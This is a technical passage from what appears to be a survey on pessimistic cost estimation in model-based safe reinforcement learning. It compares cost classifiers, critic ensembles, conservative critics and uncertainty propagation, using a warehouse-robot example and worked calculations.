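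The loss is much smaller in the setting that the compact bound assumes. Wendl and colleagues assume that the cost and the dynamics share one kernel, a function that measures how similar two situations are and so how far the model can generalise from one to the other. In a Gaussian process, the standard model of this type, the uncertainty depends on where the agent has collected data, not on what it observed there. With the same kernel and the same assumed noise, the cost and each state dimension are therefore equally uncertain at any point. For four state dimensions, the joint penalty is only about 12% higher than the separate ones.

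Using the same kernel for the cost and dynamics models implies that costs generalise across the warehouse in the same way as motion. This fails at a painted line where the cost jumps, because the wheels roll the same way on both sides.

Practitioners usually tune the weight instead of deriving it, and a joint measure can then hide uncertainty about the cost. If $\|\sigma_n\|=0.3$ and $\sigma_n^c=0.1$, the joint length is 0.316, so the cost model's uncertainty adds only 0.016. The theoretical weight is large enough to make up for this, but a smaller tuned weight may not be. A single number also doesn't show whether the agent needs more driving or more labelled examples of unsafe states. SOOPER's ablations vary the dynamics penalty's weight but don't isolate the cost margin's contribution.

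### When unsafe examples are rare

If the cost is always 0 or 1, the cost model is a classifier, and most of its training examples are safe states. At the cost rates As and colleagues recorded while training LAMBDA, a classifier that labelled every state safe would have been right about 95 to 98% of the time. Liu and colleagues warn that a single neural network may learn to do this and still have high accuracy. The problem grows as the agent becomes safer, because it encounters fewer unsafe states.

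A cost model can predict the average cost correctly and still not help the policy choose a safer route. For example, if 3% of steps are unsafe, a model that predicts 0.03 everywhere has the correct average but rates every route the same. Shmueli and Shperberg construct a one-step problem in which the cost model can't distinguish the unsafe action from the safe one. The Lagrange multiplier, which they set from real cost, grows without limit, but the policy stays unsafe because putting more weight on identical predictions doesn't make it favor the safe action.

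As and colleagues respond to the imbalance by giving unsafe examples more weight in the classifier's training loss. If the true probability of an unsafe label is $p$ and unsafe examples count $w$ times as much as safe ones, the prediction that minimises the expected loss is

$$q=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}.$$

With $w=9$, a true probability of 0.1 becomes a prediction of 0.5, while probabilities of 0 and 1 stay the same.

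Liu and colleagues keep safe and unsafe data in separate buffers and limit the ratio of safe to unsafe examples in training. On average, keeping one safe example in nine has the same effect as $w=9$. They also replace the neural network with LightGBM, which builds a sequence of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. They chose it because it works better on imbalanced data and takes little computation.

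A third option is to leave the training alone and lower the threshold at which the agent treats a state as unsafe. For a flexible classifier with plenty of data, this is also equivalent to reweighting. A weight of $w$ with the usual threshold of 0.5 marks the same states as no weight with a threshold of $1/(1+w)$, which is 0.1 for $w=9$. With limited data, the results can differ because reweighting can also change which patterns the classifier learns.

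These remedies shift a prediction whether or not the model is uncertain about it, so they are not pessimism in the sense used here. Suppose the classifier predicts a 0.1 probability that a pass is unsafe at each of two corners. The robot has taken the first corner 1,000 times, and 100 of those passes were unsafe. It has never taken the second, where 0.1 is the average of several classifiers' predictions, which have a standard deviation of 0.1. Reweighting with $w=9$ raises both predictions to 0.5. A confidence margin with $\beta=2$ raises the first to about 0.12 and the second to 0.3. After 10,000 more passes through the first corner, its margin would almost disappear, but the reweighted model would still overstate the corner's cost fivefold.

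That overestimate matters in a CMDP because the budget limits expected cost. An agent can remove it by dividing the predicted odds by $w$, which recovers $p$ and may keep what the classifier learned from the extra weight. The agent could then add a margin for epistemic uncertainty.

The margin has to come from disagreement between models, because a single classifier's variance, $p(1-p)$, doesn't separate risk from lack of data. The classifier may predict a probability of 0.5 because half the passes through a well-sampled corner are unsafe, or because it has too little data about the corner. The variance is 0.25 in both cases.

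A method can be pessimistic about the dynamics without being pessimistic about the learned cost function. The robust planner of Liu and colleagues takes the worst prediction across its dynamics ensemble, but it scores every simulated trajectory with the same LightGBM classifier. If that classifier fails to mark the pedestrian lane as unsafe, the planner can consider five different paths across the lane and assign no cost to any of them. LightGBM combines many trees, but each contributes part of a single prediction, so the differences between them don't measure uncertainty. CAP's rule for Car-Racing shifts its classifier's score by an uncertainty, but only one about the next state.

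### A hazard that is missing from the data

Suppose the warehouse robot has collected a lot of data but has never entered the pedestrian lane, and the agent trains five cost classifiers on those data. For a position in the lane, where the true cost is 1, the classifiers predict 0.001, 0.002, 0.001, 0.003 and 0.002.

The mean prediction is 0.0018 and the standard deviation is about 0.00075, so with $\beta=2$ the pessimistic cost is 0.0033. If the robot spends 50 steps in the lane, the estimated total cost is about 0.17, while the true total is 50. The pessimistic cost would reach the true cost only with $\beta$ above 1,300, which would make almost everywhere else look unsafe too. Measuring the disagreement in the classifiers' raw scores, before they become probabilities, only raises the pessimistic cost to 0.004.

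The classifiers agree because nearly everything in their data that looked like open floor was safe, and the lane looks like open floor. Starting each network from different random weights doesn't supply the missing unsafe examples, and reweighting doesn't help because there are none of this kind to weight. A threshold low enough to catch a prediction of 0.003 would probably reject much of the ordinary floor as well. The dynamics penalty doesn't help either if the wheels roll normally on paint.

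When learning from images, the cost models can also agree on a wrong prediction because they all receive the world model's compressed internal state, not the image. Shmueli and Shperberg point out that unless this state is trained to predict cost, training does not encourage it to retain information about cost. If the compression discards a thin painted line, five cost classifiers that share the state receive the same input with or without the line, so disagreement between them cannot reveal the omission.

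Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on images by learning the dynamics from the output of a pretrained image network, and SOOPER stayed within budget. The task was to swing up a pole without letting the cart cross two lines. The cart's position matters for the swing as well as for the cost, so encoding it was useful for more than predicting cost. A harder test would be a cost that depends on a floor marking with no bearing on reward.

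A Gaussian process's uncertainty, by contrast, returns to a preset level far from the recorded data, even if every recorded cost was zero. If that level is 0.5 and $\beta=2$, the upper bound in the unvisited lane is about 1, which covers the true cost. The calibration assumption in Appendix C requires this coverage, and an ensemble of classifiers can easily fail to provide it. But every other unvisited place gets the same bound, including harmless aisles. The method also works only if the lane is far from the data in the model's inputs. If the inputs leave out the paint and the robot has driven on similar floor nearby, the uncertainty in the lane may be low.

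The remaining option is to supply the missing information. Accident records and simulated collisions can provide unsafe examples without causing new accidents, and a designer who knows where the lane is can specify the lane cost by hand.

### Measured errors in a learned cost model

Shmueli and Shperberg tested a learned cost model on three simulated running and walking tasks, in which a team of agents controls one robot and incurs cost for exceeding a speed limit. Over the first million interactions, the mean absolute difference between the average predicted cost and the average real cost in each training batch was 0.004 per step on HalfCheetah, and 0.003 and 0.001 on two versions of a four-legged robot.

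Over a 14-step simulated window, the largest of these comes to about 0.05 after discounting. The budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode works out to about 0.33 over the same window, so a margin of this size would use roughly a sixth of the budget. The true bias may be smaller, because random variation between batches inflates an average of absolute differences. Late in training on HalfCheetah, the signed difference averaged 0.0004 per step, with a standard deviation of 0.0006 across three runs, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

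The predictions also followed the real cost as it rose and fell during training. On one of the four-legged tasks, they stayed near zero for about 400,000 interactions and rose when the cost first appeared. On the other, they sometimes dropped to about −0.01. Costs can't be negative, so an agent should raise such predictions to zero to prevent them from acting as a bonus for the policy.

These figures say little about individual mistakes. Within a batch, an overestimate in one state cancels an underestimate in another. The batches also came from the model's own training data, not from new episodes or from the simulated states where the policy trains. And speed is a favourable case, since unsafe steps are common once the robot learns to run and the cost depends on a single quantity. (The paper's main text calls this cost binary, while the appendix with the measurements calls it continuous.)

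Rare costs are harder to predict, and there is less evidence about them. In the StarCraft battle, where the cost counts lost units, the cost model's average error was under 1% of the real cost. But a model that predicted the average cost at every step would have no average error, and its predictions would never show when a unit was about to be lost. Shmueli and Shperberg say they have not measured how often the model predicts the steps on which a unit is lost.

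Measuring a classifier's miss rate requires many unsafe examples. Even if the classifier caught all 30 unsafe steps in a held-out test, its true miss rate could be almost 10% at 95% confidence.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the StarCraft cost model had learned more than an average. When the policy ignored predicted cost, the team averaged a cost of 5.28 per battle and won 63% of battles. When predicted cost and reward had equal weight, the average cost fell to 1.75 and the win rate rose to 97%. The same change on HalfCheetah cut the cost per episode from around 400 or more to below 3. The policy's training signal in these tests also depended on the dynamics model and the cost critic, so the improvements can't be attributed to the cost model alone.

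## Pessimism about the cost critic

An agent can also add its margin to the cost critic's estimate. With short rollouts, the critic supplies most of the predicted cost, so this margin has a large effect. The margin is already in units of long-run cost, so the designer doesn't have to choose a factor for converting uncertainty about the state, in metres for example, into cost. The errors the margin covers depend on how the agent trained the critic.

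Part of a cost critic's error comes from fitting, because the network has limited capacity and training and has to generalise between states. Bootstrapping then spreads that error, since an underestimate at one state lowers the target for every state that leads to it. The policy makes this worse by shifting towards actions whose cost the critic underestimates, and those underestimates enter the next round of targets. A critic trained on simulated rollouts also inherits the errors of the dynamics and cost models.

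Comparing several critics can reveal fitting and bootstrapping errors, but it reveals errors inherited from a model only if the critics learned from models that make different mistakes. If the warehouse robot's dynamics model wrongly predicts that the robot always stops short of the pedestrian lane, five critics trained on that model's rollouts will all learn this prediction and estimate a low cost, so comparing them won't reveal the error.

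A critic's estimates can also be pessimistic even if the critic adds no margin to them. Wendl and colleagues train SOOPER's critic on step costs that already include a penalty for dynamics uncertainty. Its estimates are therefore high where the dynamics are uncertain, but they do not account for the critic's fitting error.

### Taking the highest of several critics

The simplest margin comes from training $M$ critics and using the highest estimate:

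$$\hat Q_c^+(s,a)=\max_{i\le M}\hat Q_{c,i}(s,a).$$

The cost critic $\hat Q_c(s,a)$ estimates the long-run cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. If the critics' errors are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest of two estimates is on average $0.56\sigma$ above their mean, the highest of four $1.03\sigma$ and the highest of ten $1.54\sigma$. Adding critics therefore increases the margin and also improves the measure of disagreement.

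*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* applies this maximum to a policy whose weights no longer change. The policy adapts to a new task only by reading a record of its recent episodes. A shield checks its proposed actions against the remaining budget $B$ and gives each one a weight proportional to

$$\exp\big(-\max(0,\ \hat Q_c^+(s,a)-B)\big).$$

An action whose estimated cost exceeds the remaining budget by 2 gets about 14% of the weight it would have had within budget. The shield makes such actions less likely but doesn't forbid them.

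The paper's analysis identifies the property that the critic needs. Leaving aside errors in the predicted next state, the estimate at each step should be at least the cost of that step plus the lowest estimate available at the next one:

$$\hat Q_c^+(s_t,a_t)\ \ge\ c_t+\min_{a'}\hat Q_c^+(s_{t+1},a').$$

If this inequality holds throughout an episode and the agent always takes the action with the lowest estimate, the episode's cost can't exceed the first estimate. The estimates needn't be accurate, as long as they fall at each step by at least the cost incurred. Where the inequality fails, the episode's cost can exceed the first estimate by up to the sum of the shortfalls, plus the extra predicted cost of any actions that didn't have the lowest estimate.

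Taking the maximum doesn't ensure that the inequality holds, and the paper calls it a "deployment-time heuristic". The table compares the maximum of four critics with their mean, using a discounted version of the test. The units of the shortfalls differ between tasks, so shortfalls can be compared only within a row.

| Task | Steps that pass, mean | Steps that pass, maximum | Average shortfall, mean | Average shortfall, maximum |
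|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom (grid) | 66.7% | 72.2% | 169 | 67.2 |
| Point robot | 93.2% | 89.8% | 0.053 | 0.248 |
| Car robot | 78.6% | 89.8% | 11.0 | 0.104 |
| HalfCheetah | 72.8% | 70.5% | 0.257 | 0.386 |
| Ant | 88.6% | 89.9% | 1.089 | 0.719 |

The maximum of the critics' estimates helped on three tasks and hurt on two. It can hurt because it raises both sides of the inequality. Suppose two critics both estimate a future cost of 5 at the current step, but at the next step one estimates 5 and the other 7. If no cost is incurred in between, the current estimate falls short of the next by 1 with the mean and by 2 with the maximum. The maximum is therefore consistent from step to step only if the critics' disagreement doesn't grow.

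An ablation on DarkRoom varied the number of critics. The average cost per episode was 1.66 without the shield, 1.24 with one critic, 1.36 with two and 0.92 with four. Return rose steadily with the number of critics, from 0.77 to 0.90. Even one critic gave a lower cost and a higher return than the unshielded policy, so checking the budget at all accounted for much of the benefit. Pessimism does not easily explain why two critics gave a higher cost than one, though the reported errors reflect differences between evaluation runs and may miss variation between training runs.

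The deployed shield also offsets some of its pessimism by comparing the highest estimate with 1.25 or 1.5 times the remaining budget, depending on the task. With a remaining budget of 10 and a factor of 1.5, an action keeps its full weight unless its highest estimated cost exceeds 15. If its true cost is just over 10, the highest estimate has to overstate that cost by about 50% before the shield makes the action less likely.

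On HalfCheetah the shield was still too strict. In about a fifth of the decisions made with budget remaining, none of the sampled actions passed the check, and sampling more actions barely helped. Average cost was 81% lower than for the unshielded policy, but return was also 39% lower.

### The maximum in training and in planning

An agent with several cost critics can use their highest estimate when it trains the critics, trains the policy or plans, and the effects are very different. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* tested several of these options in SPOWL, a 2025 world-model agent with five cost critics. Using the highest estimate in the critics' training targets led to overestimated costs and worse policies, while using the lowest led to underestimated costs and dangerous violations. SPOWL uses the average estimate instead.

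Applying the maximum only to the policy's constraint was generally safer than using the average, but on two tasks, PointGoal2 and PointPush1, it reduced reward without making the agent safer.

Bootstrapping probably explains why the maximum did more damage in the training targets. Suppose the five critics' errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate is then 0.12 too high on average. This excess counts once in the policy's constraint, but it enters the training targets at every step, because each target ends with a maximum that the critics then learn to predict. With a discount of 0.99 and a task that never ends, the excess could build up to 11.5. The same process can inflate the cost critic of LAMBDA, which learns from the worst of five sampled models. The Q-barrier critics also learn from maxima, taking the higher of two randomly chosen critics in each target,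 but the DarkRoom episodes last only 30 steps, which limits the build-up.

SPOWL's planner puts its pessimism elsewhere. For each simulated step it takes the highest prediction of several cost models, then adds the average of the critics for everything later:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma_c^t\,\max_j \hat c_j(\hat s_t,a_t)+\gamma_c^H\,\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M\hat Q_{c,i}(\hat s_H,a_H).$$

The planner looks only three steps ahead. If costs were constant and the discount $\gamma_c$ were 0.99, those steps would make up 3% of the total discounted cost, and the other 97% would have no margin.

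SPOWL's trained agents nevertheless had average costs between 0.3 and 5.4 per episode on seven tasks. One likely reason is that the policy has to keep the critics' average estimate below 0.1, a very strict limit. Such a limit leaves room for underestimates everywhere, whether or not the critics disagree, but it can also slow learning. In SPOWL's experiments with a planner that had a fixed limit on long-run cost, reward began to rise only after the critics' initially high estimates had fallen below the limit. Those estimates were high because the early policy was unsafe, and a further margin would presumably have prolonged the delay.

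### Raising the cost of unfamiliar actions

A critic can be pessimistic without measuring its uncertainty at all. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a single critic to overestimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. Their method is model-free, so the critic inherits no error from a dynamics model. With $y$ as the usual training target and $\mathcal D$ as the recorded data, they minimise

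$$\alpha\Big(-\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi}\hat Q_c(s,a)+\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\hat Q_c(s,a)\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big(\hat Q_c(s,a)-y\big)^2 .$$

The first term raises the estimated cost of actions that the current policy would take. The second lowers it for recorded actions, and the third fits the critic to its targets. The idea comes from conservative Q-learning, an offline method that lowers reward estimates in the same way.

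Setting the derivative to zero shows how large the margin is. If the critic could take any value at each state and action, each update would give

$$\hat Q_c(s,a)=y(s,a)+\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathcal D}(a\mid s)}-1\right),$$

where $\pi_{\mathcal D}$ is how often each action occurs in the data at that state. Suppose the robot can take a shortcut or wait. The policy takes the shortcut 60% of the time, but it makes up only 20% of the recorded choices. With $\alpha=0.1$, the update adds 0.2 to the shortcut's cost and subtracts 0.05 from the cost of waiting. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the margin is 0.1. This average is never negative, but the estimate for an individual action can be too low.

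The formula doesn't include the number of visits, so a shortcut that makes up 20% of the data gets the same margin after 100 recorded choices as after 100,000. The margin shrinks when the data come to resemble the policy, which may or may not happen as the agent learns. If the two already match, the margin is zero even if the agent has visited the state only twice.

During exploration, the agent samples actions from the policy and checks each one's estimated cost against a threshold. In practice, it draws up to 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimate, whether or not any pass. Overestimating every action's cost by the same amount would therefore not change which action it takes, so the method relies on raising the estimates for unfamiliar actions more than for familiar ones. Rejected actions never enter the data, but the policy may keep proposing them, so the training loss keeps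 pushing their estimated costs up. If the agent wrongly rejects a safe action early on, it may never collect the data needed to correct the estimate.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues bound the failure probability of each new policy, with high probability, by

$$\chi+\zeta-\frac{m_c}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\sqrt{2\delta_{\mathrm{KL}}}\;\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\chi$ is the permitted failure probability, $\zeta$ is sampling error and $\delta_{\mathrm{KL}}$ limits how far the policy can change in one update. An action's relative cost is its cost compared with the policy's usual cost in that state, and $m_c$ is the critic's average overestimate of it. The last term accounts for the new policy visiting different states, and $\epsilon_c$ is the largest average relative cost of the new policy's actions in any state. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta_{\mathrm{KL}}=0.01$, $m_c$ has to be 14 times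 $\epsilon_c$ to cancel that term. If $\epsilon_c$ were 0.05, the critic would have to overestimate a probability by 0.7.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including driving through a maze with traps and walking on four legs. The most useful comparison here is with a method that replaced the conservative training with an ensemble of critics. Both methods ended up with almost no failures, but the conservative critic reached that point much earlier in training. Even with $\chi=0$, it still allowed quite a few failures early on, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute mainly to the critic's poor fit. Some failures are also unavoidable because the agent learns what a failure is only from a signal that it has failed.

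*Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) found that this kind of training produced overestimates of the safety value for a point mass controlled by its acceleration, a system simple enough that the true value is known. The error seemed larger where the safety value changed more steeply from one state to the next.

### Extending the idea to simulated states

The conservative safety critic raises cost estimates only at recorded states. A model-based agent also needs a margin at simulated states it has never visited. *COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) provides such a margin for reward in offline learning. It trains the critic on a mixture of recorded and simulated transitions, lowers the critic's reward estimates at the states and actions the policy visits in the model, and raises them at the recorded ones.

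Reversing the sign gives a version for cost. Let $\hat\rho$ be the share of time the policy spends at each state and action in the model, $\rho_{\mathcal D}$ their share of the recorded data, and $\nu$ the fraction of recorded transitions in the mixture. If the simulated transitions in the mixture also come from the current policy, each update adds

$$\alpha\;\frac{\hat\rho(s,a)-\rho_{\mathcal D}(s,a)}{\nu\,\rho_{\mathcal D}(s,a)+(1-\nu)\,\hat\rho(s,a)} .$$

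For anything that occurs only in simulation, $\rho_{\mathcal D}$ is zero and the added cost is $\alpha/(1-\nu)$. With an even mixture of real and simulated data, this is $2\alpha$ per step, whether the robot is just beyond its recorded route or at the far end of an unknown building. A network that generalises between nearby states will make the added cost less uniform, but the formula contains no estimate of the model's error. At $\gamma=0.99$, a robot that stayed outside the data permanently would accumulate a discounted added cost of $200\alpha$. The added cost covers the model's errors only if $\alpha$ is large enough, because the simulated part of the critic's training data still comes from the model.

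Yu and colleagues consider it an advantage that COMBO doesn't estimate uncertainty, since they found such estimates inaccurate in some offline problems. They choose $\alpha$ and $\nu$ without testing the policy in the real environment, by picking the settings that give simulated actions the lowest estimated values relative to recorded ones. COMBO scored highest on 9 of 12 tasks in a standard simulated-robot benchmark. Those scores measure reward, so they don't show how well the reversed version would detect a rare hazard.

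### One model behind the critics, or several

Suppose again that the agent has five critics, and write the estimate of critic $i$ as $\hat V_i=V_i+e_i$. Here $V_i$ is the policy's long-run cost in the model that the critic learned from, and $e_i$ is the critic's own error. If all five learned from the same model, $V_i$ is the same for each, and their disagreement measures only the spread of the errors $e_i$. If each learned from its own model and the critics' errors are unrelated to the models, the two variances add:

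$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat V_i)=\operatorname{Var}(V_i)+\operatorname{Var}(e_i).$$

Suppose a policy's long-run cost is 12, 14, 18, 25 and 31 in five models, its true cost is 27, and the budget is 25. The critics' errors have a standard deviation of 1. With five critics all trained on the third model, the highest estimate would be about 19, so the agent would accept the policy. With five critics each trained on a different model, the highest estimate would be about 31, so the agent would reject it.

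Disagreement between cost critics won't reflect differences between the dynamics models if every critic trains on the same mixture of simulated data. Many agents simulate each step with a randomly chosen member of the dynamics ensemble and pool the results. A critic trained on that pool learns the long-run cost when the dynamics change at random from step to step, so all the critics will approach the same number even if the models differ.

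SPOWL's five critics also share a model, a single dynamics network. Their training targets use real costs but evaluate the next step at an internal state predicted by this network, so disagreement among the critics can't show that the network is wrong. The Q-barrier critics avoid that error because they learn from observed next states. But they share the encoder that turns the record of recent episodes into their input, so their disagreement can't reveal information that the encoder leaves out.

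Using a separate critic for each model also affects how the margin builds up. Each critic evaluates one model for the whole future, so the highest of the five estimates corresponds to an adversary that picks one model and keeps it. If a single critic's targets use the worst model at every step, the adversary can switch models between steps. For the robot that might skid at either of two junctions, but not at both, separate critics would give a cost of 10 and the single critic 20.

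### Disagreement between Bellman targets

An agent can keep one critic and still use several models. For a given state and action, it computes the critic's training target once under each dynamics model $\hat P_i$, then adds a multiple of the spread to the target:

$$u_{\mathrm{target}}(s,a)=\operatorname{Std}_i\Big(\hat c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat P_i(s,a)}\hat V_c(s')\Big).$$

MOBILE, a 2023 method for offline learning, uses disagreement of this kind to penalize reward estimates. A per-step penalty such as MOPO's depends on the models' predictions of the next state, whereas a penalty based on this disagreement depends on how much the differences between those predictions matter for future cost. It therefore matches the dynamics term of the error identity more closely, because that term also compares the values of next states. However, the identity uses the true cost value, and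 the agent has only its critic.

Suppose three models predict that the robot will stop at one spot, and two predict that it will stop half a metre further on. The standard deviation of the predicted position is then 0.24 m. The table compares a per-step penalty of 10 per metre with the disagreement between targets at $\gamma=0.99$.

| Where the robot stops | Critic's cost at the two spots | Per-step penalty | Disagreement between targets |
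|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of an empty aisle | 1 and 1 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Edge of the pedestrian lane | 1 and 6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Edge of a lane the critic has missed | 1 and 1 | 2.4 | 0 |

In the empty aisle, the per-step penalty applies to uncertainty that makes no difference. In the last row it still offers some protection, while the critic-based margin disappears where the robot needs it. A critic whose estimates start near zero everywhere would also produce almost no disagreement early in training, however poor the dynamics models are. The margin becomes more accurate as the critic improves, but it can't compensate for a hazard missing from the critic's estimates.

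### Propagating a variance

Adding a standard deviation to every target amounts to assuming that all the errors have the same sign. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and their variances add rather than their standard deviations. In 2018, O'Donoghue and colleagues introduced an uncertainty Bellman equation, which propagates variances from step to step as the ordinary Bellman equation propagates costs.

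*Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023) gives an exact version. Let $p$ be a dynamics model drawn from the posterior, $Q^p$ the policy's long-run value in that model, $\bar Q$ the average of $Q^p$ over models and $\bar p$ the average model. The variance $U(s,a)$ of $Q^p(s,a)$ over models satisfies

$$U(s,a)=\gamma^2\Big(u(s,a)+\mathbb E_{s'\sim\bar p,\;a'\sim\pi}\big[U(s',a')\big]\Big),$$

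$$u(s,a)=\mathbb V_{\bar p}\big[\bar Q(s',a')\big]-\mathbb E_p\Big[\mathbb V_p\big[Q^p(s',a')\big]\Big].$$

The theorem applies to cost when the values are costs and the agent knows the cost function. The term $u$ is the total variance of the next step's value under the average model, minus the part due to randomness within each model. A pessimistic agent would use $\bar Q+\beta\sqrt U$.

An earlier equation, which the paper credits to Zhou and colleagues (2020), has a larger local term $w$ in place of $u$. It therefore gives an upper bound on the variance. By the law of total variance, $w$ is the variance across models of the expected next value when every model uses the same $\bar Q$. This is the squared disagreement between Bellman targets, apart from the discount. The paper shows that the surplus is

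$$w(s,a)-u(s,a)=\mathbb E_p\Big[\mathbb V_p\big[Q^p(s',a')-\bar Q(s',a')\big]\Big],$$

which is never negative. It measures how much a model's deviation from the average differs between the possible next states.

To see where the surplus comes from, suppose the robot leaves the loading bay for aisle one or aisle two with equal probability, and the agent knows this but not the long-run cost of either aisle. Its estimates of the two costs are independent, each with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. Without discounting, the expected cost from the loading bay is the average of the two, which has a variance of $(16+16)/4=8$. The earlier equation averages the two variances instead, which gives 16, and its local term is zero because the agent knows the probabilities. The exact local term is −8, which corrects the total to 8. A margin of two standard deviations then falls from 8 to 5.7.

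The exact result requires that uncertainty about one step is independent of uncertainty about what follows, and that the robot never returns to a state within an episode. Real dynamics often break the first condition. Suppose the robot takes 100 corners, and uncertainty about its grip adds a standard deviation of 0.1 to the cost of each. If the grip at each corner is a separate unknown, the total cost has a standard deviation of 1, as the variance equation predicts. If the uncertainty at every corner comes from the same worn tyre, the standard deviations add up to 10, and both the exact equation and the earlier one understate the uncertainty tenfold. Critics trained on separate models can handle either case, provided the differences between the models reflect the real uncertainty about grip, because each critic estimates the cost of the whole route under one model's assumptions.

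The equation also assumes that the agent can calculate the values in each model exactly. It accounts only for uncertainty about the dynamics, so a critic's fitting error would need a separate margin.

### Tail averages measure something else

Some critics estimate how much a policy's cost varies between episodes. Worst-case soft actor-critic, a model-free method from 2021, limits the average cost of the worst few episodes, known as conditional value at risk. The robot that spends every fortieth episode in the pedestrian lane has an average cost of 25, but its average over the worst 5% of episodes is 500, so a budget of 25 on the worst-5% average would rule out its policy.

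The calculation looks much like an epistemic margin. If costs are normally distributed, the average of the worst 5% of episodes is 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, and an ensemble with $\beta=2$ adds twice its own standard deviation. But the ensemble's standard deviation shrinks as the agent collects data, while the standard deviation of the costs does not, so the tail average of the robot in the example would still be 500 after a million more episodes.

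Critics can also disagree widely about a cost when each one predicts little variation between episodes. In an aisle where the robot has never driven, a single critic may predict a cost of 3 with no variation, so its tail average is also 3. Several critics trained on different models might predict 1, 3 and 20 for the same aisle, and this spread indicates that the agent's cost estimate is unreliable.

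A method's name is not a reliable guide to which kind of uncertainty it measures. In *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023), which uses the same variance theorem, the risk comes from uncertainty about the dynamics. By contrast, SAMBA, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues describe, limits the tail average of total cost. It uses a learned dynamics model, so it could still underestimate the tail if that model is wrong. To guard against both high tail costs and model error, an agent could train one critic per dynamics model to estimate the tail average, then use the highest estimate.

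## How conservative each choice is and what it costs to compute

A margin that is too large makes the agent give up reward, and some margins take far more computation than others. It is hard to judge the size of a margin from benchmark results, because the agents also differ in their networks, tasks and training. A problem small enough to solve by hand lets us compare margins with everything else equal.

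### One shortcut, five dynamics models

Suppose the warehouse robot can take a shortcut beside the pedestrian lane. With probability $p$ it gets stuck in the lane permanently. Otherwise it gets through and never incurs a cost. A stuck robot is in someone's way on only some steps, so its average cost per step is $c$, a number between 0 and 1. This cost starts one step after the robot takes the shortcut and, with $\gamma=0.9$, adds up to $c\,(0.9+0.9^2+\dots)=9c$. The expected cost of the shortcut is therefore $9pc$.

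The agent has five dynamics models, which estimate $p$ as 0.02, 0.06, 0.10, 0.14 and 0.18. Its cost models estimate $c$ to be between 0.4 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.5. The budget is 1.0.

| Method | Calculation | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal models | $9\times0.10\times0.5$ | 0.45 |
| Worst cost model | $9\times0.10\times0.6$ | 0.54 |
| Worst dynamics model | $9\times0.18\times0.5$ | 0.81 |
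| Worst of both | $9\times0.18\times0.6$ | 0.972 |
| Dynamics penalty | $0.45+0.9\times0.08\times10$ | 1.17 |
| Highest of five critics, all trained on the mean model | $9\times0.10\times0.5$ | 0.45 |
| Highest of five critics, each trained on its own model | $9\times0.18\times0.5$ | 0.81 |

The critics in the last two rows fit their models perfectly and use the mean cost of 0.5.

Each estimate is also the smallest budget at which the agent would take the shortcut. No combination of plausible models gives a cost above 0.972, so the shortcut is within budget whichever combination is right, but an agent that uses the penalty still rejects it.

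A low estimate isn't necessarily a good sign. Suppose the five models instead gave $p$ as 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.5. The mean would still be 0.10, so critics trained on the mean model would still estimate 0.45, but the worst dynamics model would give 2.25, more than twice the budget.

### Why the penalty exceeds the worst case

Each model's probability of getting stuck is within 0.08 of the models' mean. An agent that looks for the worst dynamics multiplies this difference by the cost of getting stuck, $9\times0.5=4.5$, which gives a margin of 0.36. The penalty that Ma and colleagues derive multiplies it by the largest future cost any state could have, $\gamma C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)=9$, which gives 0.72. They use the largest cost because they assume nothing about which states the probability moves between.

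The next table varies how bad it is to get stuck but keeps the same five dynamics models. The last column halves the penalty weight.

| Cost per step when stuck | Nominal | Worst dynamics | Full penalty | Half penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 1.17 | 0.81 |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.081 | 0.765 | 0.405 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

The full penalty matches the worst case only when the hazard is as severe as possible. In the last row, the models disagree only about which of two safe places the robot will reach, such as aisle three or aisle four. No model predicts any cost, but the penalty is still 0.72, so an agent with a budget of 0.7 would refuse a harmless action. Critics trained on separate models would all estimate zero cost.

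Halving the weight gives exactly the right margin for a hazard with a cost of 0.5 per step, but underestimates the worst case by 0.36 when the cost is 1. Anyone who tunes the weight by hand faces this problem because the same weight applies to every pair of states the models might confuse.

The penalty could have been larger. Ma and colleagues define model error using functions with values between −1 and 1. For two models that differ by 0.08 in the probability of getting stuck, this definition gives an error of 0.16, because it counts both the probability lost from the safe state and the probability gained by the hazard. They use half of this in their proof, which is too small for their stated definition but enough when costs are never negative, because future cost then ranges from 0 to 10 instead of from −10 to 10.

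An agent could use its cost models to reduce the penalty. Their predictions of $c$ are at most 0.6, so the largest plausible future cost is 5.4, which lowers the penalty to 0.43 and the total to 0.88. The agent would then accept the shortcut. But the penalty would depend on the cost models, and if they missed a hazard entirely, the penalty would be too small at that hazard.

This kind of uncertainty usually shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of visits. If the mean stays the same, the largest shift has to fall from 0.08 to 0.061 to bring the penalised cost down to 1.0, which takes about 1.7 times as many passes through the shortcut. The agent can't make those passes while it rejects the shortcut, so the data would have to come from elsewhere, such as similar routes that it accepts.

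### Five models, several possible margins

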